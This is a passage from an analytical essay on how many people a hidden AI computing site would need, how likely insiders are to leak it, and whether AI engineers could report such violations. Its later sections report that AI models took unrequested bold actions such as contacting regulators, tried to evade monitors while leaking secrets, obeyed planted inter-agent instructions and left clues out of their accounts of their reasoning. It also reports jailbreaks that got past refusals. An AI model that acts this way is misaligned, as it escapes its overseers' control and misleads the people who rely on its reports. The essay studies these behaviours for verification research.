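Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three older AI models. They found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The papers also list 85, 222 and 712 "core contributors", respectively.

These counts leave out many people who might have noticed a violation, such as data centre builders, maintenance workers, suppliers' employees and some of the developers' own product staff. GPT-4's total also excludes Microsoft employees, although OpenAI's paper thanks Microsoft for designing and managing the infrastructure. Each company also decided for itself who counted as a contributor, so the figures don't show that Gemini took four times as many people as GPT-4.

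These counts may be too high for a secret project. OpenAI, Meta and Google were preparing models for the public, and a project with no customers could skip some of that work. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, before AI systems wrote most of the code at leading companies.

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 level. But engineers increasingly spend their time directing and reviewing the work, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, so these figures don't mean that Anthropic could manage with a tenth of its engineers, let alone one in 45.

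Another of Anthropic's estimates is more useful for judging how many people a project needs. Based on ratings by its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Claude did not lead about three-quarters of it, so a secret project trying to match Anthropic would have needed many researchers that summer. But Claude's share is rising so quickly that an estimate of the staff needed could be badly out of date within a year.

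A secret project also might not have to match Anthropic. Scher guesses that worldwide effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level if an agreement made the research illegal, so a small team might be enough to get ahead. To use AI systems as researchers, the team would need a capable model on its own chips, since sending its plans to another company's servers could expose the project.

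Running a finished model takes far fewer people than developing one. An owner who already has a copy would probably need only one to five engineers to install it, start it and fix problems. Someone who wants to run many digital minds but not improve them might therefore need hardly any software staff, even without further automation.

### How many of them would understand?

Most people who work on a data centre know little about it. According to Construction Digest, three main contractors shared the work at Abilene, and many smaller firms worked under them. Daniel Gonzalez, a truck driver who delivers electrical components to the second Stargate site, told Chow that he doesn't think much about what is being built there.

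But one of the electricians Chow interviewed knew the reason for the hurry. "It's the whole AI race," he said, and described working 60-hour weeks so that the companies could catch up with Google. He and another electrician had signed non-disclosure agreements, but both spoke anonymously about poor working conditions. The other man said workers were told that cold drinking water was a luxury. Owners who want builders to keep quiet therefore have a reason to treat them well.

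The Abilene electricians could know what they were building because the president of the United States had announced the project on television. The owner of a hidden site would presumably tell electricians that they were wiring an ordinary data centre or a factory. Once the racks arrived, they could easily tell that it wasn't a factory, but they probably couldn't tell that it wasn't an ordinary data centre.

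Only the owner, the buyers who arrange false paperwork, the site manager and probably some of the operating staff would have to know that the site was secret. That might be 10 to 30 people at a 10-megawatt site. Even fewer would know what the programs were doing.

### Estimates for a 10-megawatt site

The table estimates how many people a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need. The current figure for builders is scaled down from Abilene's, and the current figure for operating staff is based on the need to keep people on duty around the clock. The other numbers are rougher guesses. "Strong automation" means AI systems that can do nearly all the software work and robots that can do most routine installation and repairs. Not counting chip makers, a project that runs an existing model would need about 120 to 270 people now and about 15 to 80 with strong automation. Most of them would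 be builders, who leave when the site is finished but still know where it is.

| Stage | People needed now | With strong automation | What would still require outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the chips | Thousands, none of whom need to know about the site | Fewer, and still none who need to know | Manufacturing, unless the owner is a state with its own chip factories |
| Buying and moving the chips | 5–20 | 2–10 | Sales and freight |
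| Building the site | 100–200 | 10–50 | Factory-built modules, heavy equipment and deliveries |
| Supplying power and cooling | 5–20 | 2–10 | A grid connection or fuel, and major repairs to chillers or turbines |
| Operating and repairing the computers | 10–20 | 0–5 | Spare parts, and faults that robots can't fix |
| Running an existing model | 1–5 | 1–2 | Nothing, if the owner already has a copy |
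| Developing a new frontier model | Dozens to hundreds | 1–20 | Perhaps nothing, if the owner already has capable AI researchers |

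## How likely is exposure when few people know?

A thousand people will probably give a secret away within a few years, while ten people may well keep it for good. The odds depend heavily on the leak rate, the chance that one person who knows a secret exposes it in a given year. Nobody has measured this rate for hidden computing projects, so calculations are much more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting whether a particular project will come to light.

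### A simple model

Suppose that N people know about a project, and that each of them has the same leak rate, p, every year, whatever the others do. One person stays silent for a year with a chance of 1 − p. For the secret to last t years, all N people have to stay silent in every one of those years. The chance that somebody exposes it is therefore:

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

The chance of exposure depends on N and t only through their product, so ten people keeping a secret for a hundred years are as likely to expose it as a thousand people keeping it for one year. The table gives the chance of exposure within five years.

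| People who know | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 5% | 40% |
| 100 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 99% | Almost 100% |

If each person who knows about a project has a 0.1% chance of leaking it each year, a project known to a thousand people would be exposed after about a year on average, and one known to ten people after about a century.

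The model can treat builders and operators as separate groups with different leak rates. Suppose 2,000 workers spend two years building a site, and each has a leak rate of 0.01% because few of them realise that anything is wrong. The chance that at least one of them exposes the site during construction is about 33%. If 20 people then run it for ten years at a leak rate of 0.1%, the chance of exposure during that period is about 18%. A short phase with many people can therefore be riskier for the owner than a long one with few.

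The workers also remember the site after they leave. If they remain as likely to report it during the ten years of operation, the chance that at least one does so in that period is about 86%, far higher than during construction. Their leak rate would probably fall as they moved on to other jobs, but a law or a reward announced years later could raise it again.

### Grimes's conspiracies

The best-known model of this kind comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which set out to show that some popular conspiracy theories are implausible. If the moon landings were faked, for instance, the 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak might all have had to keep quiet. His formula for the chance of exposure is slightly different:

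L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

The inner part, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a given year. Grimes treats it as the average number of exposures per year and assumes that they happen at random moments. The result is almost the same as in the simple model for small groups, but the chance of exposure is lower for very large ones because the average cannot exceed one exposure a year. Grimes calculates that a moon-landing hoax would have a 95% chance of exposure after 3.7 years, whereas the simple model would give about 1.8 years with the same leak rate.

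To estimate that rate, he used three real scandals. In the first, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected internet users' data through its PRISM programme, which the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. In the second, the Tuskegee study, American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. The third involved unreliable forensic tests at the FBI. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each scandal broke, and worked backwards to find p.

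| Scandal | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.02% |

He used the lowest of the three rates, about 4 in a million, for his main results. At that rate, a thousand people would have a 2% chance of exposing a secret within five years, and ten people a 0.02% chance. About 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5% risk of exposure. His paper therefore poorly supports the common belief that any secret shared by a thousand people soon comes out.

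The rate is so low partly because Grimes counted far more people than can have known, such as the NSA's entire staff for PRISM. He did this on purpose, because a low leak rate makes a conspiracy theory harder to debunk, so his argument is stronger when it succeeds. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, the leak rate would be about 0.04%, a hundred times higher. If only the FBI's 28 hair analysts had known about its bad tests, the rate for that case would be about 0.4%.

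### The correction and the critics

Within days of publication, a reader using the name nmrqip pointed out an error in Grimes's calculations (*Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, 2016). Where the number of conspirators fell over time, Grimes had calculated the risk as if only the final, smaller number had been involved from the start. His curves therefore showed a declining chance that the secret had already come out, which is impossible.

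*Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over the whole period. His main results stood because they assumed a constant number of people. But the error would matter a lot for a data centre, where most of the people involved leave once it is built. In the example with 2,000 builders and 20 operators, the original formula would have left out the builders.

Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, makes more serious complaints. There are only three examples, their headcounts are guesswork, and none involves a group of 10 or 20 people. All three are secrets that came out, so secrets that are still being kept are left out. Robbins adds that the chance of a leak might change over time, since some secrets matter less as the years pass.

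Grimes accepted in his paper that using only exposed cases might make his estimate of the leak rate too high, but he thought his generous headcounts more than made up for this. He also cited Watergate as a small conspiracy that was exposed quickly. Chris Bauch, who edited the paper for the journal, replied to critics in nmrqip's thread that three estimates were better than none. The economist Richard Tol thought three were too few to support any conclusion. Robbins and Tol have the better case, at least for small groups. Watergate can't show how often groups of ten keep a secret, because the groups that keep one don't become famous.

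In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), Grimes used the same rate and stated two of his assumptions more clearly. He assumed that leaks are independent of each other and that the process is memoryless, so people who have kept a secret for ten years are as likely to expose it next year as people who learned it yesterday.

The weapons programmes give other rough values. One of the 150 people in Dimona's plutonium plant spoke publicly in 20 years, a rate of about 0.03% per person per year, which is close to Grimes's figure for the FBI. The Soviet biological programme had around 60,000 staff at its height and went about 15 years before its first defector, so its rate was very roughly one in a million per person per year. Most of those staff knew only a cover story or a small piece of the work, which probably explains much of the difference.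 These cases have the same bias as Grimes's, because they too were exposed.

A leak rate between 0.01% and 1% seems plausible for people who understand what they are hiding, though it could be lower in a police state. At the Dimona rate, ten people would have less than a 2% chance of exposing a project within five years.

### What silence proves

If years go by and nobody reports a hidden project, a verifier can become more confident that there isn't one. How much more confident depends on how many people would have known about it.

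If a verifier's suspicion of a hidden project is 10%, about 100 of every 1,000 such situations involve one. With a thousand insiders per project, each with a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, fewer than one of those 100 projects will still be secret after five years. The other 900 situations produce no leaks because there is no project. A verifier who has heard nothing after five years can therefore lower the suspicion from 10% to below 0.1%.

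If each project has only ten insiders, about 95 of the 100 will still be secret after five years, so five years without exposure are almost no evidence of compliance. The suspicion falls only to about 9.6%, or to about 6% even with a leak rate of 1%.

Silence also means little if the verifier's methods can't reach the people who know. For example, if people in a country have no safe way to contact the inspectors, p is close to zero however many of them know.

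An inspectorate could try to measure p by staging a harmless violation with the host government's consent and seeing whether anyone reports it. But this would mostly show what people do when their government doesn't mind, and it could be badly misleading in a country where the government itself is cheating.

A report is also weaker evidence when few people could have made it. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone will invent a convincing story about a hidden project over five years, whether or not one exists. If a project would have a thousand insiders, each with a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, hearing such a story should raise a 10% estimate that the project exists to about 85%. With ten insiders, the estimate should rise to only about 27%, because a true report from such a small group would be nearly as unusual as a false one.

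### People are not dice

Real insiders differ from those in the model in several ways, and most of the differences help the owner.

The owner chooses who knows about the project. If careful selection cuts each person's yearly chance of leaking from 0.1% to 0.01%, the chance that a thousand people expose the project within five years falls from 99% to 39%. For ten people it falls from 5% to 0.5%. But a large project can't be as selective as a small one. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the Manhattan Project's security officers couldn't be choosy about talent, and most of the spies who got in acted out of ideology. Vetting also takes time: a standard American government background check can take months or even years, according to AI Frontiers. The owner of a ten-person project could avoid most of these problems by recruiting old friends. A small project is therefore likely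 to have a lower leak rate per person as well as fewer people who could leak.

Compartmentalisation lowers the chance of exposure by limiting how many people know that a site is secret. If only 20 people know, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it per year, the chance of exposure within five years is about 10%. A published list of declared facilities would let electricians check whether the site they work on is declared. If that raised the number who know to 200, the chance of exposure would rise to 63%. Most electricians would never look, so the real gain would be smaller, but publishing the list would still be one of the cheapest ways to make a secret harder to keep.

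Splitting a project between sites has a similar effect. In the simple model a single leak exposes everything, but a technician who knows about only one of 20 sites can't reveal the others. The owner might lose a twentieth of the chips and carry on, unless inspectors found records or staff there who led them to the other sites.

A government can also watch the people who know about the project and stop them before they reach anyone, which is much easier with ten people than with a thousand. If it catches half of those who try to report, the effective leak rate halves. Mulligan expects that security services could use crime-prediction AI to forecast where foreign intelligence officers will operate, which would make it harder for those officers to meet a source. Human watchers may learn something about the secret and could then leak it too, but AI systems could do much of the watching without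 anyone else finding out.

The assumption that people decide independently may be the least realistic. Staff who work together hear the same propaganda, fear the same police and often hold the same beliefs about the other side. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 50% chance that a project's culture is so strong that nobody ever leaks, and a 50% chance that each person's leak rate is 0.2% a year. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of exposure within five years falls from 99% to 50% for a project of a thousand people, and hardly changes for a project of ten.

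This makes silence weaker evidence that no large project exists. After five quiet years, a verifier who began with a 10% suspicion of a hidden project would lower it only to about 5%, because the silence might mean that everyone was loyal. A verifier should therefore be wary of very high probabilities of exposure from any model that assumes independence. The same influence can also make exposure more likely, since one defector may encourage others to come forward.

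Rewards and protection help the verifier by raising p. If they raise it from 0.1% to 1%, ten people become about eight times as likely to expose the project within five years. Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that money can bring more people forward, but nothing shows that it could raise p tenfold among people chosen for their loyalty. The owner can also counter the reward by paying people to stay quiet, which costs much less for ten people than for a thousand.

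Finally, somebody has to believe the report. According to Grimes, the FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, before the scandal became public, and they ignored him. If inspectors act on only one report in four, a thousand people with an annual leak rate of 0.1% still have a 71% chance of exposing a project within five years, but ten people have only a 1% chance. The larger group would also produce about five reports on average, which could support each other. A group of ten would rarely produce even one, so an inspector who waited for a second report would probably never receive it.

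### Removing the people

Automation directly reduces the number of people who know about a project (N). For a 10-megawatt site that runs an existing model, strong automation might cut N from 120–270 people to 15–80. If each person had a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, the chance of exposure within five years would fall from 45–74% to 7–33%.

That overstates the risk from the builders, most of whom wouldn't know they had anything to report. If only the 10 to 30 people who know the site is secret could expose it, the chance of exposure would be only 5% to 14% even today. By telling people less, a careful owner can therefore already get much of the secrecy that automation would provide.

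Baker and colleagues accept that automation could weaken all three channels, but expect a project to still need leaders, builders and maintenance staff. They add that rules might require people to oversee the AI systems. This is a fair point about companies that follow such rules, but the owner of a secret project would already be breaking the law and could do without the overseers. Leaders are also the least likely to report a project, because it is their own.

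The builders and maintenance staff are the stronger part of the reply, because robots are still a long way from replacing them. AI is automating research and programming first, so the people who understand what the programs do are being replaced before those who know where the building is. This matters little for enforcing a limit on chips, because an electrician can still report a violation. But it may remove the only people who could describe how an owner treats digital minds.

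*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, explains why the loss could be greater than the fall in numbers alone. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who hold some power because they can refuse to cooperate. The paper argues that sufficiently advanced AI would let a leader replace these people with systems loyal to one person. A small group could then develop new weapons, for example, without any human workers who might blow the whistle.

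The argument is about seizing power, but it also applies to hidden computing. The simple model treats workers only as people who might report the project, but they can also resign, ask awkward questions, or make the owner worry about how they would react to an order. An owner who needs 50 engineers has to find 50 people willing to mistreat digital minds or break an international agreement, and some who refuse will remember the offer. An owner who can use AI engineers instead may not have to recruit anyone.

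Forethought describes AI that outperforms top human experts and can also do physical work, which is well beyond what robots can do in late 2026. It cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 an hour with mass production. But even cheap robots won't replace technicians if they can't handle the cables. Forethought also doesn't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, so the owner would have to make them loyal.

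Automating an existing project may increase the risk of exposure for a while. People who lose their jobs still know the secret and may now resent the owner. Grimes considered a darker case in which conspirators disappear quickly, and thought it would cause panic and disunity among the rest. Vanunu had resigned from Dimona before he revealed its secrets, so N in the model should include former staff. A project that uses machines from the beginning would be much safer from exposure than one that replaces its staff later.

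Scher thinks automation both hinders and helps verification, because AI systems that do research are harder to find than human researchers, but government monitoring of them raises fewer objections. Closer monitoring helps mainly with computers that inspectors already know about.

Such a machine might be small. Scher cites work by Barnett showing that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to come up with about half of the innovations in two leading AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An AI system could therefore do this research illegally on chips its owner held legally, with perhaps one person knowing. Scher adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. To find out which are worth using, the owner would eventually need more chips and would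 become easier to detect.

### How much could China hide?

The most detailed public attempt to estimate the size of a covert AI project is in *AI 2040*, a scenario from AI Futures Project. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's lifelong promise. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, make AI research public, and delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* presents this plan, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a best guess about what will happen.

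One supplement, "Covert AI Projects", estimates how much computing power China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before the agreement. A reader quotes the estimate in the comments on *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a follow-up post from the same group. Assuming that both the diversion and the American response were competent, the group is 80% confident that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

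That median project size does not account for detection, so informants could still expose the project later. At the ratio of power to computing planned for the Shackelford campus, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would draw nearly 600 megawatts. Building the sites would take about 4,000 people at Abilene's ratio of workers to power. If they worked for two years with a leak rate of 0.01%, there would be about a 55% chance that at least one of them exposed a site. Better chips would reduce the number of builders needed by 2029, and splitting the project between sites would limit what each builder could reveal.

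The supplement's detection methods also include what the group calls "AI Silver Bullet" technologies, such as lie detectors and ways to audit AI systems without exposing private information. With a reliable lie detector, exposure would no longer depend on anyone's willingness to talk. If it caught 80% of liars, questioning one of the ten people who knew would be far more likely to expose the project than waiting five years for any of them to come forward. The verifier would still need to get one of those ten to submit to questioning, and would have to deal with false alarms. The follow-up post argues for speeding up this research, provided it is open enough that no single government or company can take control of it. Openness wouldn't prevent the abuse that worries Baker and colleagues, though.

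Members of the group had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain about their estimate, and they write that more work could improve the analysis a lot. The estimate also depends on competent American enforcement, and the record of chip smuggling gives little reason to assume that.

Its condition about unambiguous evidence excludes the most likely kind of human report, one person's word. A critic argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the scenario has no procedure for settling disputes between the two governments beyond bargaining and threats. Such a dispute would arise if one government believed an informant's story and the other denied it. The critic also objects that the plan would give governments access to almost everything people do with AI. Kokotajlo's group could reasonably answer that relying on people instead would be less intrusive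 but would expose very few small projects.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan's case for safety is that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centres that owners could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with public projects. The follow-up post estimates that, once AI systems were improving themselves, a project with a tenth of the computing power would progress about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

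One commenter thought 1.5 million H100-equivalents was still far too many. The commenter estimated that this much computing power could do the work of 1.5 million to 6 million human brains, and said a secret project might use it to recreate methods that everyone else had agreed to avoid. A reply on behalf of the group stressed that the figure didn't yet account for detection, and explained that the plan relies on computing power for progress because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects.

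That may be a good answer if the danger is that a secret project will overtake everyone else. It doesn't help with digital minds, because an owner can mistreat them without being ahead of anyone. Nobody knows how much computing power a digital mind would need, but if the commenter's figures are even roughly right, a project small enough to be harmless in a race could still hold millions of them.

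## Could the AI systems that replace staff report violations?

An AI system that does an engineer's work on a hidden project gets much of the information the engineer would have had, so it could in principle report the project too. But the owner usually decides what information the system receives and whom it can contact, and may also be able to change how it behaves. AI reporting is therefore most promising when someone other than the owner controls the model.

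### Engineers that have to report

Baker and colleagues suggest in a footnote that an agreement could require developers to train all automated AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. They acknowledge that people could remove this behaviour or never build it in, but argue that doing so would bring humans back into the project, and those humans could report it.

The people who retrain a model not to report violations could expose the project themselves, but this restores only a little of the chance of exposure lost when AI replaces staff. Retraining might take only three people. If each had a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, there would be about a 1.5% chance that one of them would expose the project within five years. They would also have to retrain the model only once, because the owner could then copy it.

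Some of those people might not know that they had helped with a violation. Developers already make models with fewer scruples for legitimate reasons. According to the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company mostly used a "helpful-only" model to test the new model, because testing sometimes requires harmful material that other models would not readily write. An owner who obtained such a model would not need to recruit anyone to remove its scruples.

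Developers can even leave a behaviour out by accident. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 obeyed many clearly harmful instructions, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because it had forgotten to include one of its training datasets. An owner could therefore deliberately leave out the training that teaches a model to report violations, and call it a mistake if anyone noticed.

Adding more AI workers also raises the chance of a report less than adding more employees does. Employees each decide whether to report, even if they influence each other. Copies of one model have all had the same training, so if the first few don't report a violation, the rest probably won't either. The owner can also test the model in thousands of simulated versions of the project beforehand, which no employer can do with a person, and use it only if it never tries to report.

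Finally, the report has to get out of the site. A site that runs an existing model may not need an internet connection, and without one the model would have to hide its message in something that people carry out. In 2025 models were bad at this kind of deception. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to complete harmful side tasks without being detected by a second model that monitored it. Claude never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning, and succeeded 19% of the time when the monitor couldn't. In one task it had to leak a secret key while scheduling meetings, and it emailed the key unencrypted along with four others. Newer models are probably better at evading controls, and an OpenAI model that broke out of a security test in July 2026 suggests this, but the site's owner can also use newer models as monitors.

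### What models do when they find wrongdoing

Some models report wrongdoing without being asked. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional drug company, with instructions to act boldly in service of its values and follow its conscience, even against routine procedures. While looking into a simple question from a simulated user, it found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a clinical trial. Before the user could intervene, it emailed the American drug regulator and a government inspector general, copying the SEC's whistleblower address and a news organisation.

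Anthropic says that the model will frequently take very bold action if it has command-line access and instructions such as "take initiative", and finds egregious wrongdoing. Anthropic doesn't say how often the model reported wrongdoing under those conditions. Across a broader set of tests, a classifier found surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested in 58 of 414 conversations, compared with 36 to 45 for three other Claude models. Not all of these actions were reports of wrongdoing.

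Anthropic later studied the behaviour more systematically with Petri, a tool it released in October 2025. In Petri, one AI model simulates the users and the workplace, and another scores what the tested model does. Anthropic gave models routine tasks at fictional organisations, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and buried evidence of wrongdoing in the files. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average whistleblowing score was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.1, slightly less for Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 0.25 for GPT-5. These scores do not measure how often each model sent a report.

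The models' instructions made a big difference. Scores were generally lowest when the instructions didn't encourage models to act independently, and GPT-5's fell below 0.05. An owner could easily exploit this by telling the model to stick to its task. Scores were also lower when the organisation's leaders weren't involved or the wrongdoing was less serious. The effect of leaders' involvement is slightly more encouraging, since the leaders of a hidden project are always involved.

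These are 2025 models, and their successors may behave differently. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

### Asking for reports

A more recent experiment tested something easier, whether models tell their own user about suspicious messages. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026) had four models look up simple facts, such as whether a reservation was active. While doing so, the models came across a message from one AI to another. The harmful messages gave instructions such as to cancel the reservation and conceal the change. Some messages were in plain text and others in ROT13, a code that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. In half the sessions, the user had asked the model to mention any messages addressed to other AI agents.

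The table shows how often the models told the user about a message for another AI.

| Message | User had not asked | User had asked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain text | 16 of 128 | 127 of 128 |
| Harmful, in code | 0 of 128 | 70 of 128 |
| Harmless, plain text | 2 of 128 | 116 of 128 |
| Harmless, in code | 2 of 128 | 70 of 128 |

Including vaguer warnings raises the total from 16 to 36, of which 29 came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models differed just as much on coded messages. When the user had asked for reports, GPT-5.6 Sol reported all 32 of the harmful messages it encountered, while Qwen3.5 reported 8. Claude's figures for coded messages are hard to interpret because a filter stopped most of those sessions.

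In 11 of the plain-text sessions, the model said nothing to the user even though its private notes and actions showed that it had understood the message.

A one-sentence request therefore led to far more reporting than the models' own initiative did. This supports Baker and colleagues' idea of requiring models to report instead of hoping they will do so unprompted. But in the experiment the request came from the user, and a user at a hidden site has something to hide and so has little reason to make it.

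### False alarms and forged files

In the Petri tests, models sometimes tried to report explicitly harmless acts, such as a company putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suspects that the models were following familiar patterns from stories more than trying to prevent harm. It concludes that whistleblowing is not generally appropriate for current AI systems, which often see limited or skewed information and misunderstand what they do see. They could also leak private information by accident.

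Even a very low error rate would produce many false reports. If models handled a billion tasks a day and wrongly reported one in a million, they would send about 365,000 false reports a year, more than 13 times the number of tips the SEC received in its latest year.

People could also exploit such a model with forged evidence. In Anthropic's test, a few invented files were enough to make the model accuse the fictional drug company of fraud. Curveball had to keep up his story in front of German intelligence officers, whereas a rival government would only have to put convincing files where the model would read them. The resulting false report could send inspectors into a military data centre for no good reason, or waste their time.

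Users dislike the idea too. VentureBeat reported a backlash against Anthropic when Claude Opus 4's behaviour became known, although the model had shown it only in tests. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes similar anger at OpenAI, even though the company's staff review conversations before anyone contacts the police. If honest companies expect their AI systems to inform on them, many will switch to systems that don't, which are the systems a hidden project would want.

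Nobody has set up an organisation to receive such reports either. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whistleblowing and the machine* that machines should report only within a system of rules. In their design, an AI system normally writes first to the organisation's own compliance office, but it may go straight to an independent auditor or a regulator if the matter is urgent. Someone then checks whether the claim is consistent with reliable evidence, and the system's identity stays in a protected vault. They warn that outsiders could exploit a reporting channel to extract secrets.

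According to Slavkovik and colleagues, the law is also unclear on whether the EU's whistleblower protection covers people who delegate the reporting to an AI system, and on who is liable when the system is wrong.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its rules for how its models should behave, forbids them to act "as an enforcer of laws or morality" and gives whistleblowing as an example. Developers and users cannot override this rule. Anthropic is less categorical. Its system card calls this kind of intervention "perhaps appropriate in principle" but warns that it could misfire.

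These objections are strong for assistants that a billion people use for all kinds of tasks. They are weaker for Baker and colleagues' proposal, which concerns automated engineers and one narrow kind of violation. A computing inspectorate could also check many of the reports by visiting an address. The owner's ability to change the model is a much bigger problem than false alarms.

### Whose model is it?

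Slavkovik and colleagues observe that an AI system answers to at least two parties, its maker and its user. The maker can watch and change the system's behaviour and inner workings, while the user can watch its behaviour and adjust some of it. Whether an AI system could expose a hidden project depends mostly on whether its maker and user are different people.

If the owner of a hidden project rents a model that runs on the maker's computers, the maker can monitor the work, so the model doesn't have to act on its own. OpenAI already uses automated monitoring to look for misuse and, after human review, may refer cases that involve severe risks to public safety to the police. An agreement could add secret AI development to what makers look for and report. Human review of the evidence avoids many false alarms. A careful owner would therefore never rent a model, but would then have to do without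 any models that are available only for rent.

An owner might instead buy a copy of the model and install it at the site. Before delivery, the maker could train the copy to refuse to help with violations or to report them, but it could not see what happened afterwards. Some of that training may survive if the owner can only give the model instructions, but it probably won't if the owner can change the model itself. The maker's staff would at least know that they had sold a copy and, unless the owner used a front company, to whom.

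Developers may also apply different rules to different models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, but it covers general-access models and not necessarily specialised ones. A government could ask for a specialised model as part of its contract.

An owner who develops a model, steals one or downloads an open one can remove any duty to report. Today's open models have no such duty, and nobody can recall the copies. Scher doubts that companies' security could stop a well-resourced state from stealing a strong model. He considers restricting chips to a list of approved models, but this works only on chips that inspectors already monitor. The nearest precedent, copy protection for films and software, has a poor record.

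AI reporting would therefore do little against a state with its own AI developers. It might work better inside a declared company that uses another firm's model. If a few managers secretly diverted chips to a forbidden project, a model that kept the company's records might detect the diversion, and the managers might be unable to alter the model.

### Refusing, keeping records and answering questions

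A model that refuses to help with violations but doesn't report them would avoid most of the objections. It would accuse nobody, need no connection to the outside world and be compatible with OpenAI's rules. Refusal could also force the owner to hire human engineers, who might then talk. But an owner with full control could retrain the model or replace it with one that complies. Even an owner without that control could mislead the model about the purpose of the work or divide it into tasks that look harmless. Refusals are also not very robust. In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, a known method of getting round them worked about a quarter of the time.

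Inspectors could also read records of what AI systems have done. Scher suggests that organisations keep logs of their code changes and computing work and hand them over on request, or enter their code in a cryptographically signed ledger so that nobody can quietly rewrite it. Another AI system could check the code and report to inspectors only whether it broke the rules, which would protect trade secrets. But someone could trick the reviewing system, and inspectors would have to confirm that it had received all the code.

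The owner of a hidden site doesn't have to keep records of its AI systems' work, and could falsify or delete any it has. The records would be useful mainly after someone else had led inspectors to the site. Scher notes that it is hard to do research without writing down ideas and experiments. The same is probably true of AI systems doing research, because many copies working on one project need to share their results. If inspectors arrived before the owner could erase everything, they might find a more complete account than any employee could give.

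Inspectors might also question a model as they would an employee. None of Scher's 28 mechanisms involves this, but it has some advantages. A model has no relatives whom the government can threaten. Inspectors could ask a thousand copies the same question, worded differently each time, and look for contradictions. Baker and colleagues point out that an AI auditor's memory can be wiped of confidential information, and the same could be done with a copy that had answered questions.

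The owner could give inspectors a different model or train the real one to give false answers. Inspectors would need separate evidence that they were questioning the model that did the work. Many models retain nothing from past tasks unless someone has saved notes or trained them on the results, so the right model might have no information about the work even if no one had tampered with it.

Even without interference, models are unreliable sources. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes mentioned a food company as if it had been involved in the model's training. The company came from fictional scenarios in Anthropic's earlier experiments, and about 150,000 transcripts of those experiments had ended up in the training data. An owner could plant a false history in the same way. Models also give incomplete accounts of their own reasoning. When Anthropic added clues to multiple-choice questions,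 models that changed their answers because of a clue often didn't mention it.

Narrow questions can also miss a violation. In seven of Guey and colleagues' sessions, a model obeyed a planted message and publicly posted the user's private filename, yet answered the user's question correctly. An inspector who asks only how many chips a model uses may get a true answer without learning what the chips are used for.

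If the hidden project runs digital minds, the model may be a victim as well as a witness, and inspectors would want to ask it how the owner treats it. An outside group, Eleos AI Research, interviewed Claude Opus 4 at length about its welfare and how it would prefer to be treated, but Anthropic isn't confident that a model's answers reveal anything meaningful about its welfare. Anthropic had trained the model to help users, not to describe its internal states accurately. An owner could even train a model to say that it is content. Inspectors would probably learn more from any records they could find of how many copies the owner ran and what the owner did to them.
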